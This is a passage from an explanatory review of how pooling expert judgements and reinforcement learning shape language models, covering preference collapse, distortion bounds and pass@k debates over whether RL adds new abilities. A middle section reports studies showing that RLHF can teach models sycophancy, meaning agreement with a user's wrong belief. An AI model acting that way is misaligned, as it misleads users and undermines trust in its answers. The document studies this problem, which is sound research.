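The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This fits the voting explanation. A weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move in a position is usually not a blunder.

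Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra mistakes at random, but a 1500 player does not resemble a careless 2000 player, because 1500 players share some gaps in their knowledge. In support, they found that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps. They could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames, and three datasets are too few to establish a cause. A small network that plays without seeing the board may also have had its own limit near 1500, since two different caps led to about the same rating.

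Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, but that experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. The researchers warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting is only one way to combine what several people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. In denoising, the experts all know the same subjects, and their separate mistakes cancel out. In selection, the model learns to follow whichever expert knows the subject. In generalization, it combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

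To study these separately, they simulated the experts. They took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each expert had its own copy of the network in which some facts were wrong, with one country, person or occupation swapped for another. The researchers generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each copy, fine-tuned small language models on these paragraphs, and then had the models complete true facts.

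In the denoising experiments, with 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) completed more than 80% of them correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The higher accuracy was possible even though each expert was usually wrong, because the wrong answers were scattered over many names. If 20 experts name the right city and the other 80 spread their answers over dozens of wrong ones, the right city still gets the most votes. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns questions with two possible answers.

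Real experts often share misconceptions, so the researchers turned to selection. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, made each expert more accurate in some clusters than in others, and controlled how closely the experts stuck to the subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It did better the more the experts kept to their own fields. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if

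E[(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b)] > 0

where the average runs over the test questions. In words, the better expert on a question has to be the one who tends to write about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones correctly, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that simply imitates the text scores 82%, without any lowering of the temperature. If each writes half the text in both fields, it scores 70%. The impossibility theorem from the chess work doesn't apply to the 82% case, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

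Generalization was much harder. A question such as "Where was the founder of this company born?" requires two facts, and a different expert knew each one. The model was larger, with 1 billion parameters, and its training data included 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised accuracy to 37%, while varying the wording of the combined examples had no effect. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the founder's name, raised accuracy to over 60%.

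Denoising needed experts who made independent mistakes, selection needed experts with different specialties who mostly wrote about them, and generalization benefited from many examples of facts being combined and, to a lesser extent, from varied wording. Abreu and colleagues built the independent mistakes and separate specialties into the simulated data, so their results show that these conditions are enough, but not how often real specialists meet them. They also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model would learn something that no combination of its sources implies.

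### Pooling judgements instead of answers

When experts judge a model's answers instead of writing their own, the arithmetic of independent and shared error still applies. If n raters score an answer and their individual errors have a typical size of σ, then

average score = true quality + shared bias + a random error of about σ/√n

If each rater's score has a random error of 2 points on a 10-point scale, averaging 100 raters reduces that error to 0.2 points. But if all of them also overrate confident writing by 1 point, its average score will still be 1 point too high, however many raters there are. A reward model fitted to their comparisons has the same weakness. It can pool judgements even when only one expert has seen each answer, because it learns what similar answers have in common, but it also learns any bias the experts share.

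RL then has much the same effect as a low temperature had in chess. With a penalty β for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). If 70% of experts prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap is about 0.85. A model that starts with even odds then ends up choosing A 70% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. If the question is a matter of taste, the lower β almost eliminates a legitimate minority view. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They illustrate the problem with a model that prefers apples to oranges by 90% to 10% when people prefer apples by only 70% to 30%, and stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

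Training amplifies shared bias in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They prove that if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model learns to favor agreement too, even with unlimited data and capacity.

The relevant lean among raters is an average of log-odds rather than a count of votes, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction by 60% to 40% in nine out of ten pairs of answers, but prefer correction by 99% to 1% in the tenth. The average slightly favors correction. Strong rejection of a few flagrant errors by nearly every expert can therefore protect a model from a widespread mild bias, at least when training pressure is weak.

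Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward. Generating more candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. They didn't trace the scores back to individual raters, so the experiment shows how optimization magnifies a bias in the reward but not where the bias came from.

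Specialists should be less prone to popular misconceptions, but a profession can have misconceptions of its own. A rater who shares a user's false belief will tend to rate a correction lower. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress may also change which answers raters reward. If stress affects raters in unrelated ways, its effects average out, but if it pushes most of them in the same direction, the bias remains in the pooled ratings even when they work separately. The effect of stress on ratings is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content. More generally, a developer who checks ratings for agreement won't notice a shared bias, because the raters who have it agree with one another.

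Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of pooling. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then pooling n raters helps only as much as pooling n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent raters, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. A developer may therefore gain more from recruiting specialists who trained in different places than from recruiting more with the same training.

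### When experts disagree for good reasons

Experts can also disagree without any of them being wrong, a case this section has not yet considered. Two lawyers may disagree because they practice in different countries, and two doctors because they treat different patients. RLHF combines such judgements without anyone deciding how to weigh them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that RLHF largely sidesteps this question, and they cite earlier findings that it can give minority groups too little weight.

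Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost. They suppose that each user values each answer at some number between 0 and 1, and define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average value / average value the trained model delivers

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the value they could have had. Each user compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in value is multiplied by a number λ (β in the paper). This number measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. With λ at 5, a user picks the answer they value more 99% of the time if they value the two answers at 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if the values differ by 0.1.

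However, pooled comparisons conceal how much people care. For example, one of two versions of some medical advice might include a warning about a drug. For the 20% of users who take the drug, the version with the warning is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The other 80% find the warning distracting, so to them the shorter version is worth 0.1 and the longer one 0. With λ at 5, the version with the warning wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, so a reward model would rate the two about equally. Yet the version with the warning has an average value of 0.2, and the shorter one only 0.08.

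Gölz and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.1 when λ is 1 and about 2.5 when λ is 5. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound. Instead of fitting a single reward, it looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

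Standard RLHF can do much worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 when λ is 5. When the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with λ. The proof uses three answers, A, B and C. Users compare A and B almost entirely with C, which the starting model almost never produces. Most users value A somewhat and B not at all, but a tiny minority strongly prefers B to C, so B does slightly better than A against C and gets the higher reward. Since training can't make C common, the model switches to B, although A is worth far more to the average user.

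This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyze RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how extreme a reward can be. In a representative case, the distortion then grows roughly in proportion to λ × B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. If the two sets match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. This favors having specialists judge the current model's own answers rather than reusing comparisons of answers from a very different model.

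These are worst-case results, and conditions may be better for expert panels. The lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per person, whereas a contractor may make hundreds. If developers record who made each judgement, they can see that some raters choose the warning almost every time while the rest have little preference. Experts can also use rubrics to show how strongly they feel, by giving the warning a large weight.

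Asking people how strongly they feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, a separate majority vote on each question removes that incentive, because a strong opinion counts no more than a mild one. But ignoring the strength of opinions also discards the information needed to see that the warning is worth more.

Another remedy is to give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user, each valuing a different one of two answers and placing no value on the other. Any single answer, or any random mixture of the two, has an average value of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's type can raise that to 1 by giving each user the answer they value.

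They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The method accounted for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Its average distortion for the worst-off group, where lower is better, was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so pooling everyone's preferences served the worst-off group worse than a random choice, even though it helped the population as a whole.

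Coffee is a matter of taste, and the method only works if the groups are identified in advance. Professional disagreements often meet that condition because the relevant facts are in the prompt. If the prompt states which country's law governs a contract, the model can follow the lawyers who practice there. The model can then resolve an apparent conflict between experts by selecting those whose judgement applies, provided that the training data records which situation each expert had in mind.

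### How far a pool can go

A pool can most easily beat its members on breadth. A model that matches a good lawyer on law and a good doctor on medicine outscores both on a test that covers the two fields. Breadth explains much of the success in the simulated selection experiment, since an expert who knows 1% of the facts is easy to beat on a test of all of them. Surpassing the lawyer at law is harder, but pooling can help by removing slips that most other lawyers would have caught, such as a missed deadline or an overlooked exception. We can therefore realistically expect one system to match each specialist's best work while making fewer careless mistakes than any of them.

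Feedback from a pool of specialists can also take a model further than imitating them would, because they can reward an answer that none of them would have thought of. If the answer combines several fields, each specialist can check the part they understand.

Pooling is less likely to favor an unfamiliar idea. Suppose one expert in 100 sees that a new approach is right and always chooses it, while the other 99 prefer the conventional answer 60% of the time. The new approach wins only about 41% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, RL would reduce its odds against the conventional answer by a factor of about 45. A developer who knew which expert to ask could prevent this by giving that expert's judgement more weight. But if no contributor can recognize the idea as an improvement, reweighting their judgements cannot give it a higher reward for the right reason.

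## The view that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable

Judges can't reward a better answer until the model writes it, even if they would recognize it. Many researchers infer that reinforcement learning works mainly by amplification, which means making the base model's occasional good answers far more frequent. They expect a trained model to be much more reliable than its base, but to solve few or no problems that the base couldn't solve given enough attempts. Their case rests partly on mathematics and partly on experiments that give both models hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

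### What the training objective favors

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective, with its drift penalty of strength β, is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over every possible answer y. The new probabilities π(y) must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for such a constraint, enforces this. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

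r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes the result as the base model tilted by the reward. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published by 2007.

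Suppose β is 0.2 and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The multiplier for the correct answer is then exp(5), or about 148. If the base model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, its weight becomes 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, against 0.99 for everything else, so its new probability is 1.48 / 2.47, or about 60%. A correct answer that starts at one in a million reaches only about 0.015%, and one that starts at zero stays at zero.

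| Chance of a correct answer before RL | After RL, β = 0.2 | After RL, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the last column shows, a weak penalty would let even a one-in-a-million answer become dominant. Finding that answer is harder. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem on each of 100 passes through the training set, it has a 0.08% chance of writing the answer at least once. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that training stalls on problems the model always fails. These are the problems that most need new ways of reasoning, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), although its title claims that a suitable sequence of problems gets around the stalling.

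The derivation assumes that the reference model π₀ never changes. If a developer reset the reference to the newly trained model after each round, three full rounds at β = 0.2 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 77%. The derivation also assumes a penalty, which some training recipes omit. Without one, the best possible model always gives a top-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start.

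The derivation also assumes that training can adjust each prompt's answers separately. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) states this as "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that no shared weights tie one probability to another. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on easy problems can make the answer to a hard one more likely before the model has ever solved it. Amplification is the natural result to expect from the mathematics, but only experiments can show whether training stays within the base model's range.

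### Base models that catch up

In the best-known experiments, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k for models before and after RLVR (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). For mathematics, they started from Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tests ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school competition. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most of these tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images.

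The RL-trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and results for code and images followed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

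To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
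| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, while pass@1 on the training problems rose by another 16.4 points. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was mostly getting better at problems it had already practiced. The drop also depended somewhat on the algorithm. Across the six algorithms that the researchers compared, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%. Three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model, but none expanded the range of problems it could solve by much.

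These runs had no penalty for drifting, so the formula above can't explain why the trained models stayed within the base model's range. They probably stayed there because they rarely wrote anything outside it for the reward to reinforce. Yue and colleagues contrast this with the board game Go, where RL discovered strategies that no person had taught it. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program, and most departures from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense. Pretraining makes it possible for the model to earn any reward, but it also keeps the search close to familiar text.

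Lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The researchers also argued that the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens, and found that the trained model's answers were among the less surprising ones to the base model. This is weaker evidence than the problem lists, because it covers two problems with 16 answers each and because low perplexity doesn't make a long answer likely. A 1,000-token solution with a very low perplexity of 1.2 still has a probability of only about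 1 in 10⁷⁹. A base model could assign a high probability to every step of a solution and still almost never get all the steps right in one attempt.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' lead at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. Base models give more varied wrong answers than models trained with reinforcement learning, so they are more likely to reach the right answer by luck.

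Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. For GSM8K, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the problems that each model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and solved 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning. The trained model also had 25 and solved 23 of them that way. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18, and the curves still crossed on those. Among the hard problems they could judge clearly, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six.

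The AIME sample is tiny, and one valid solution to a problem doesn't mean that the other correct answers came from valid reasoning. The programming results are more convincing, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests and is very unlikely to do that by luck. Guessing may exaggerate the base model's lead in mathematics, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### What a teacher can add

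Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates worked solutions from a stronger one, had a different effect from RL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions outperformed its base model whether the two were allowed few attempts per problem or many. The solutions contained ways of reasoning that the small model would rarely have produced by itself.

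Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked more closely at the difference by counting distinct solutions. They drew 256 answers per problem from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped answers with similar text. The averages for the smallest models on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
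| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After SFT on a teacher's solutions | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

RL mostly removed wrong solutions, whereas imitating the teacher added correct ones. However, similar wording is only a rough guide to similar reasoning, and the models came from different developers who used different training data. The teacher, DeepSeek R1, had also been through extensive RL itself. Its solutions were new to the small models, but R1 may have learned to write them in either pretraining or RL.

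### When researchers control the pretraining data

Developers rarely publish their base models' pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether an ability that appears during RL was already in the data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format. Two sets had solutions in different styles of code, and the third had solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then ran RL on grade-school problems and tracked which format the models used.

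The models quickly settled on one format. The 150-million-parameter model usually chose the simplest code, mostly during the first pass through the training problems, when its accuracy also rose fastest. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. In this setting, much of the apparent learning was the model choosing among styles it had already seen.

RL did not always favor the most accurate format. With one mixture, the base model wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a simpler one, and RL moved it to the simpler one. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the base model used the formats in about the same proportions, but RL now moved it to the first format. The simpler format had been more accurate at the start, and accuracy fell. By contrast, RL moved the billion-parameter model to ordinary language, its rarest format, and that model ended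 up more accurate than the smaller one.

Two results fit less easily with pure amplification. After RL on grade-school problems alone, a billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test. Training on one set of prompts changed answers to others, an effect the closed-form derivation leaves out. The billion-parameter models also improved at pass@64 on recent AIME problems, with little or no gain at pass@1. Those models had seen solutions to problems like the ones in MATH-500 during pretraining, so they may have been recovering something they already knew, but the range of hard problems they could solve did not shrink.

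Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 steady. But when Yue and colleagues added a mild penalty to their runs, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. A penalty for drifting therefore doesn't reliably protect a model's range.

### The few choices that matter

If RL only amplified the base model's own preferences, a developer could get the same benefit without any reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with power sampling, which makes the base model's more probable answers even more probable, much like lowering the temperature but applied to whole answers. RL raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME, and on the easier MATH-500 it recovered only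 a small part of RL's gain.

The researchers then let the base model write but had the RL-trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, was enough to recover 35% of it. Using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement got 14.7% of attempts correct, compared with 18.4% when using the trained model's.

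In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found a similar concentration in a 14-billion-parameter model. Half of the total change in token probabilities occurred at the 5% of tokens where the base model's predictions were least certain.

These findings support a more specific version of the view. The base model can carry out nearly all of the reasoning, but at a few turning points its probabilities don't indicate which way to go, and it learns this from the reward. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than make the model more confident. These few choices can matter a great deal in a long solution. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 4% of an average answer came to about 250 tokens, and a model that had to get even 20 such choices right by luck would rarely succeed.

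The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone. When the base model generated most of the text, the system could still produce some solutions that RL had made rare.

### An older claim about alignment

The idea that post-training only brings out what a model already knows predates RLVR. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RL. Across 300 prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Against an OpenAI model trained with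 human feedback, the figure was 65%.

The hypothesis has been hard to test because its terms are loosely defined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that neither supporters nor critics had settled what counted as "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) points out that the prompts in *LIMA* favoured the hypothesis because they mostly tested conversation, where a change of style can greatly improve a response. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest, and concludes that superficial changes explain much of alignment, especially in safety, but not all of it.

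Yang (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, extends the claim to reasoning. Yang describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, although about half of the answers in the training examples were wrong. Yang infers that the model already had the ability to reason before fine-tuning, and that pretraining limits what any later method, including RL, can achieve.

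The experiment doesn't establish a ceiling. In the same comparison, a model trained on 800,000 worked solutions reached 72.6%, so there was a lot left to learn after the first 1,000. Yang also started from a model that had already been through post-training. Yang agrees with Yue and colleagues that RL brings out existing abilities, but they interpret very similar fine-tuning differently. Yang takes it to bring out existing abilities too, whereas Yue and colleagues take imitating a teacher's solutions as a way to add new reasoning. A gain in pass@1 can't settle the disagreement, because it could come from new reasoning or from more reliable use of existing abilities.

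### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and a few hundred steps of RL on a narrow set of problems, while developers now run RL at a far larger scale. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a reasoning model then close to the frontier, gave the same result. But that model dates from June 2025. They also named larger models and more varied training among the possible ways past the limit.

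Verma's case report describes a test too small to settle much. It tests a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of RL. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. Verma canceled a longer run because of this result.

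That may have been a sensible way to save money, but a difference of one problem could easily be chance. If RL had given the model a one-in-ten chance of mastering each of the ten unsolved problems, there would still have been a 35% chance that it mastered none of them. The run also improved pass@1 by only 2.1 points, so it wasn't a strong test of what RL can do. Verma accepts that the result applies to one training setup, and that longer runs on more varied tasks, with periodic resets of the reference model, might turn out differently.

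Some researchers report new abilities under such conditions, particularly when a task requires a model to combine skills it already has. These results would contradict the stronger claim that no form of RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, but they would be consistent with the results above, which show how common recipes affected particular models.

### What reliability is worth

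Even if RL only made existing abilities more reliable, it could still greatly change what a model is useful for. A base model's rare successes are of little use in expert work, where finding the one good draft among 100 is often the hard part. Yue and colleagues themselves called RLVR "highly useful in practice" in their talk. There is also plenty of room to improve reliability, since with every algorithm in their experiments, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

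Reliability also changes what a model can do in long tasks. Suppose a job requires 20 steps to all go right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the job about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Training that only raised reliability on familiar steps from 50% to 99% would therefore take the model from almost never finishing the job to usually finishing it. If going beyond the base model means solving problems that the base model almost never solves, this training would qualify, even though none of the steps is new.

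### From automatic checks to expert judgement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from RLVR, but the formula for the optimum holds for any reward, including a reward model fitted to experts' comparisons or a score from their rubric. The model also still has to produce a good answer before anyone can reward it. The crossing curves may not appear with expert feedback, and few researchers could check, because grading 256 attempts at each of 100 legal memos would take 25,600 expert judgements per model.

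Partial credit in a rubric helps a model improve before it can write a perfect answer, but it also makes training favour the best answers less strongly. Suppose an outstanding memo earns 1.0 and a competent one 0.8. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the outstanding memo against the competent one by exp(1), or about 2.7. If competent memos were 100 times as common at the start, they would still be about 37 times as common afterwards. The factor would be about 148 if the competent memo had earned nothing, so experts who want outstanding work have to score it well above competent work.

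Besides scoring answers, experts can write solutions or correct a model's drafts. When developers use this text for SFT, it can show the model something it would hardly ever have produced itself, as the teacher's solutions did in distillation. The parallel is imperfect, because the teacher, DeepSeek R1, wrote out its reasoning at length, while a specialist's finished memo leaves out most of the thinking behind it.

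## The view that reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Researchers who think reinforcement learning (RL) builds new abilities mostly accept that it has to start from something the base model can do. They argue that RL can teach composition, which means combining existing skills into a procedure the model could not carry out before. A child who can add and can multiply single digits still has to learn long multiplication, and few people would call that becoming more reliable at arithmetic. The best evidence comes from experiments with invented skills, because the researchers know exactly what the model had learned before RL began.

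### Learning f and g, then f(g(x))

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes the vowels, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "planet" into "plnt" and then into "plnttnlp".

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers showed the model each function's code, collected its correct worked answers and fine-tuned it on them with the code removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model with RL on functions from one group, rewarding only the right final string, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

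RL on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25% and accuracy on longer chains was close to zero. When the training included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practiced a chain longer than two. A model trained on the same pairs with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which means imitating its own correct answers, solved 15% of new pairs, compared with 64% for RL, and never more than 2.6% of chains of three.

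The pass@k results depended on the length of the chain. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' study. On chains of five, the RL-trained model's lead widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they used problems that the base models could already solve given enough attempts, so the models had little need to learn anything else during RL.

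The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that knew the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Without any RL on Countdown itself, it solved about 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs. A model that had the string training but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

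These results are compatible with amplification on the training problems. The starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. RL probably strengthened a general habit of working outwards from the innermost function, which made longer chains solvable.

### Shortcuts that were not in the pretraining data

Llama's pretraining data presumably included many nested functions in ordinary code, so RL may have revived a habit from pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this doubt by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Each of its 20 symbols can expand into certain short strings, which can contract back into that symbol. The pretraining data contained chains of single expansions and contractions.

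In the RL stage, the model received a long string and had to contract it to the symbol it came from. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format of the answer. The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens and made the harder problems too long to solve within that limit one contraction at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts.

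It did this by learning shortcuts. When "ae" contracted to "c" and "bc" to "a", the trained model contracted "bae" directly to "a". Such shortcuts became more common than single contractions only after about 12,500 rounds of training. Many experiments that found no new abilities trained for only a few hundred steps.

RFT also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Up to a positive factor, and leaving out some technical details, GRPO changes the frequency of any feature of the answers in proportion to

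share of successes with the feature − share of failures with the feature

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of the 4 successes (25%) and 6 of the 12 failures (50%). GRPO makes the shortcut rarer because it is more common in the failures than in the successes. RFT discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one that used the shortcut.

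The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 4B, a pretrained language model, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. On 160 problems that were too long to solve this way, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of them in 16 attempts, using at least one valid shortcut every time. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

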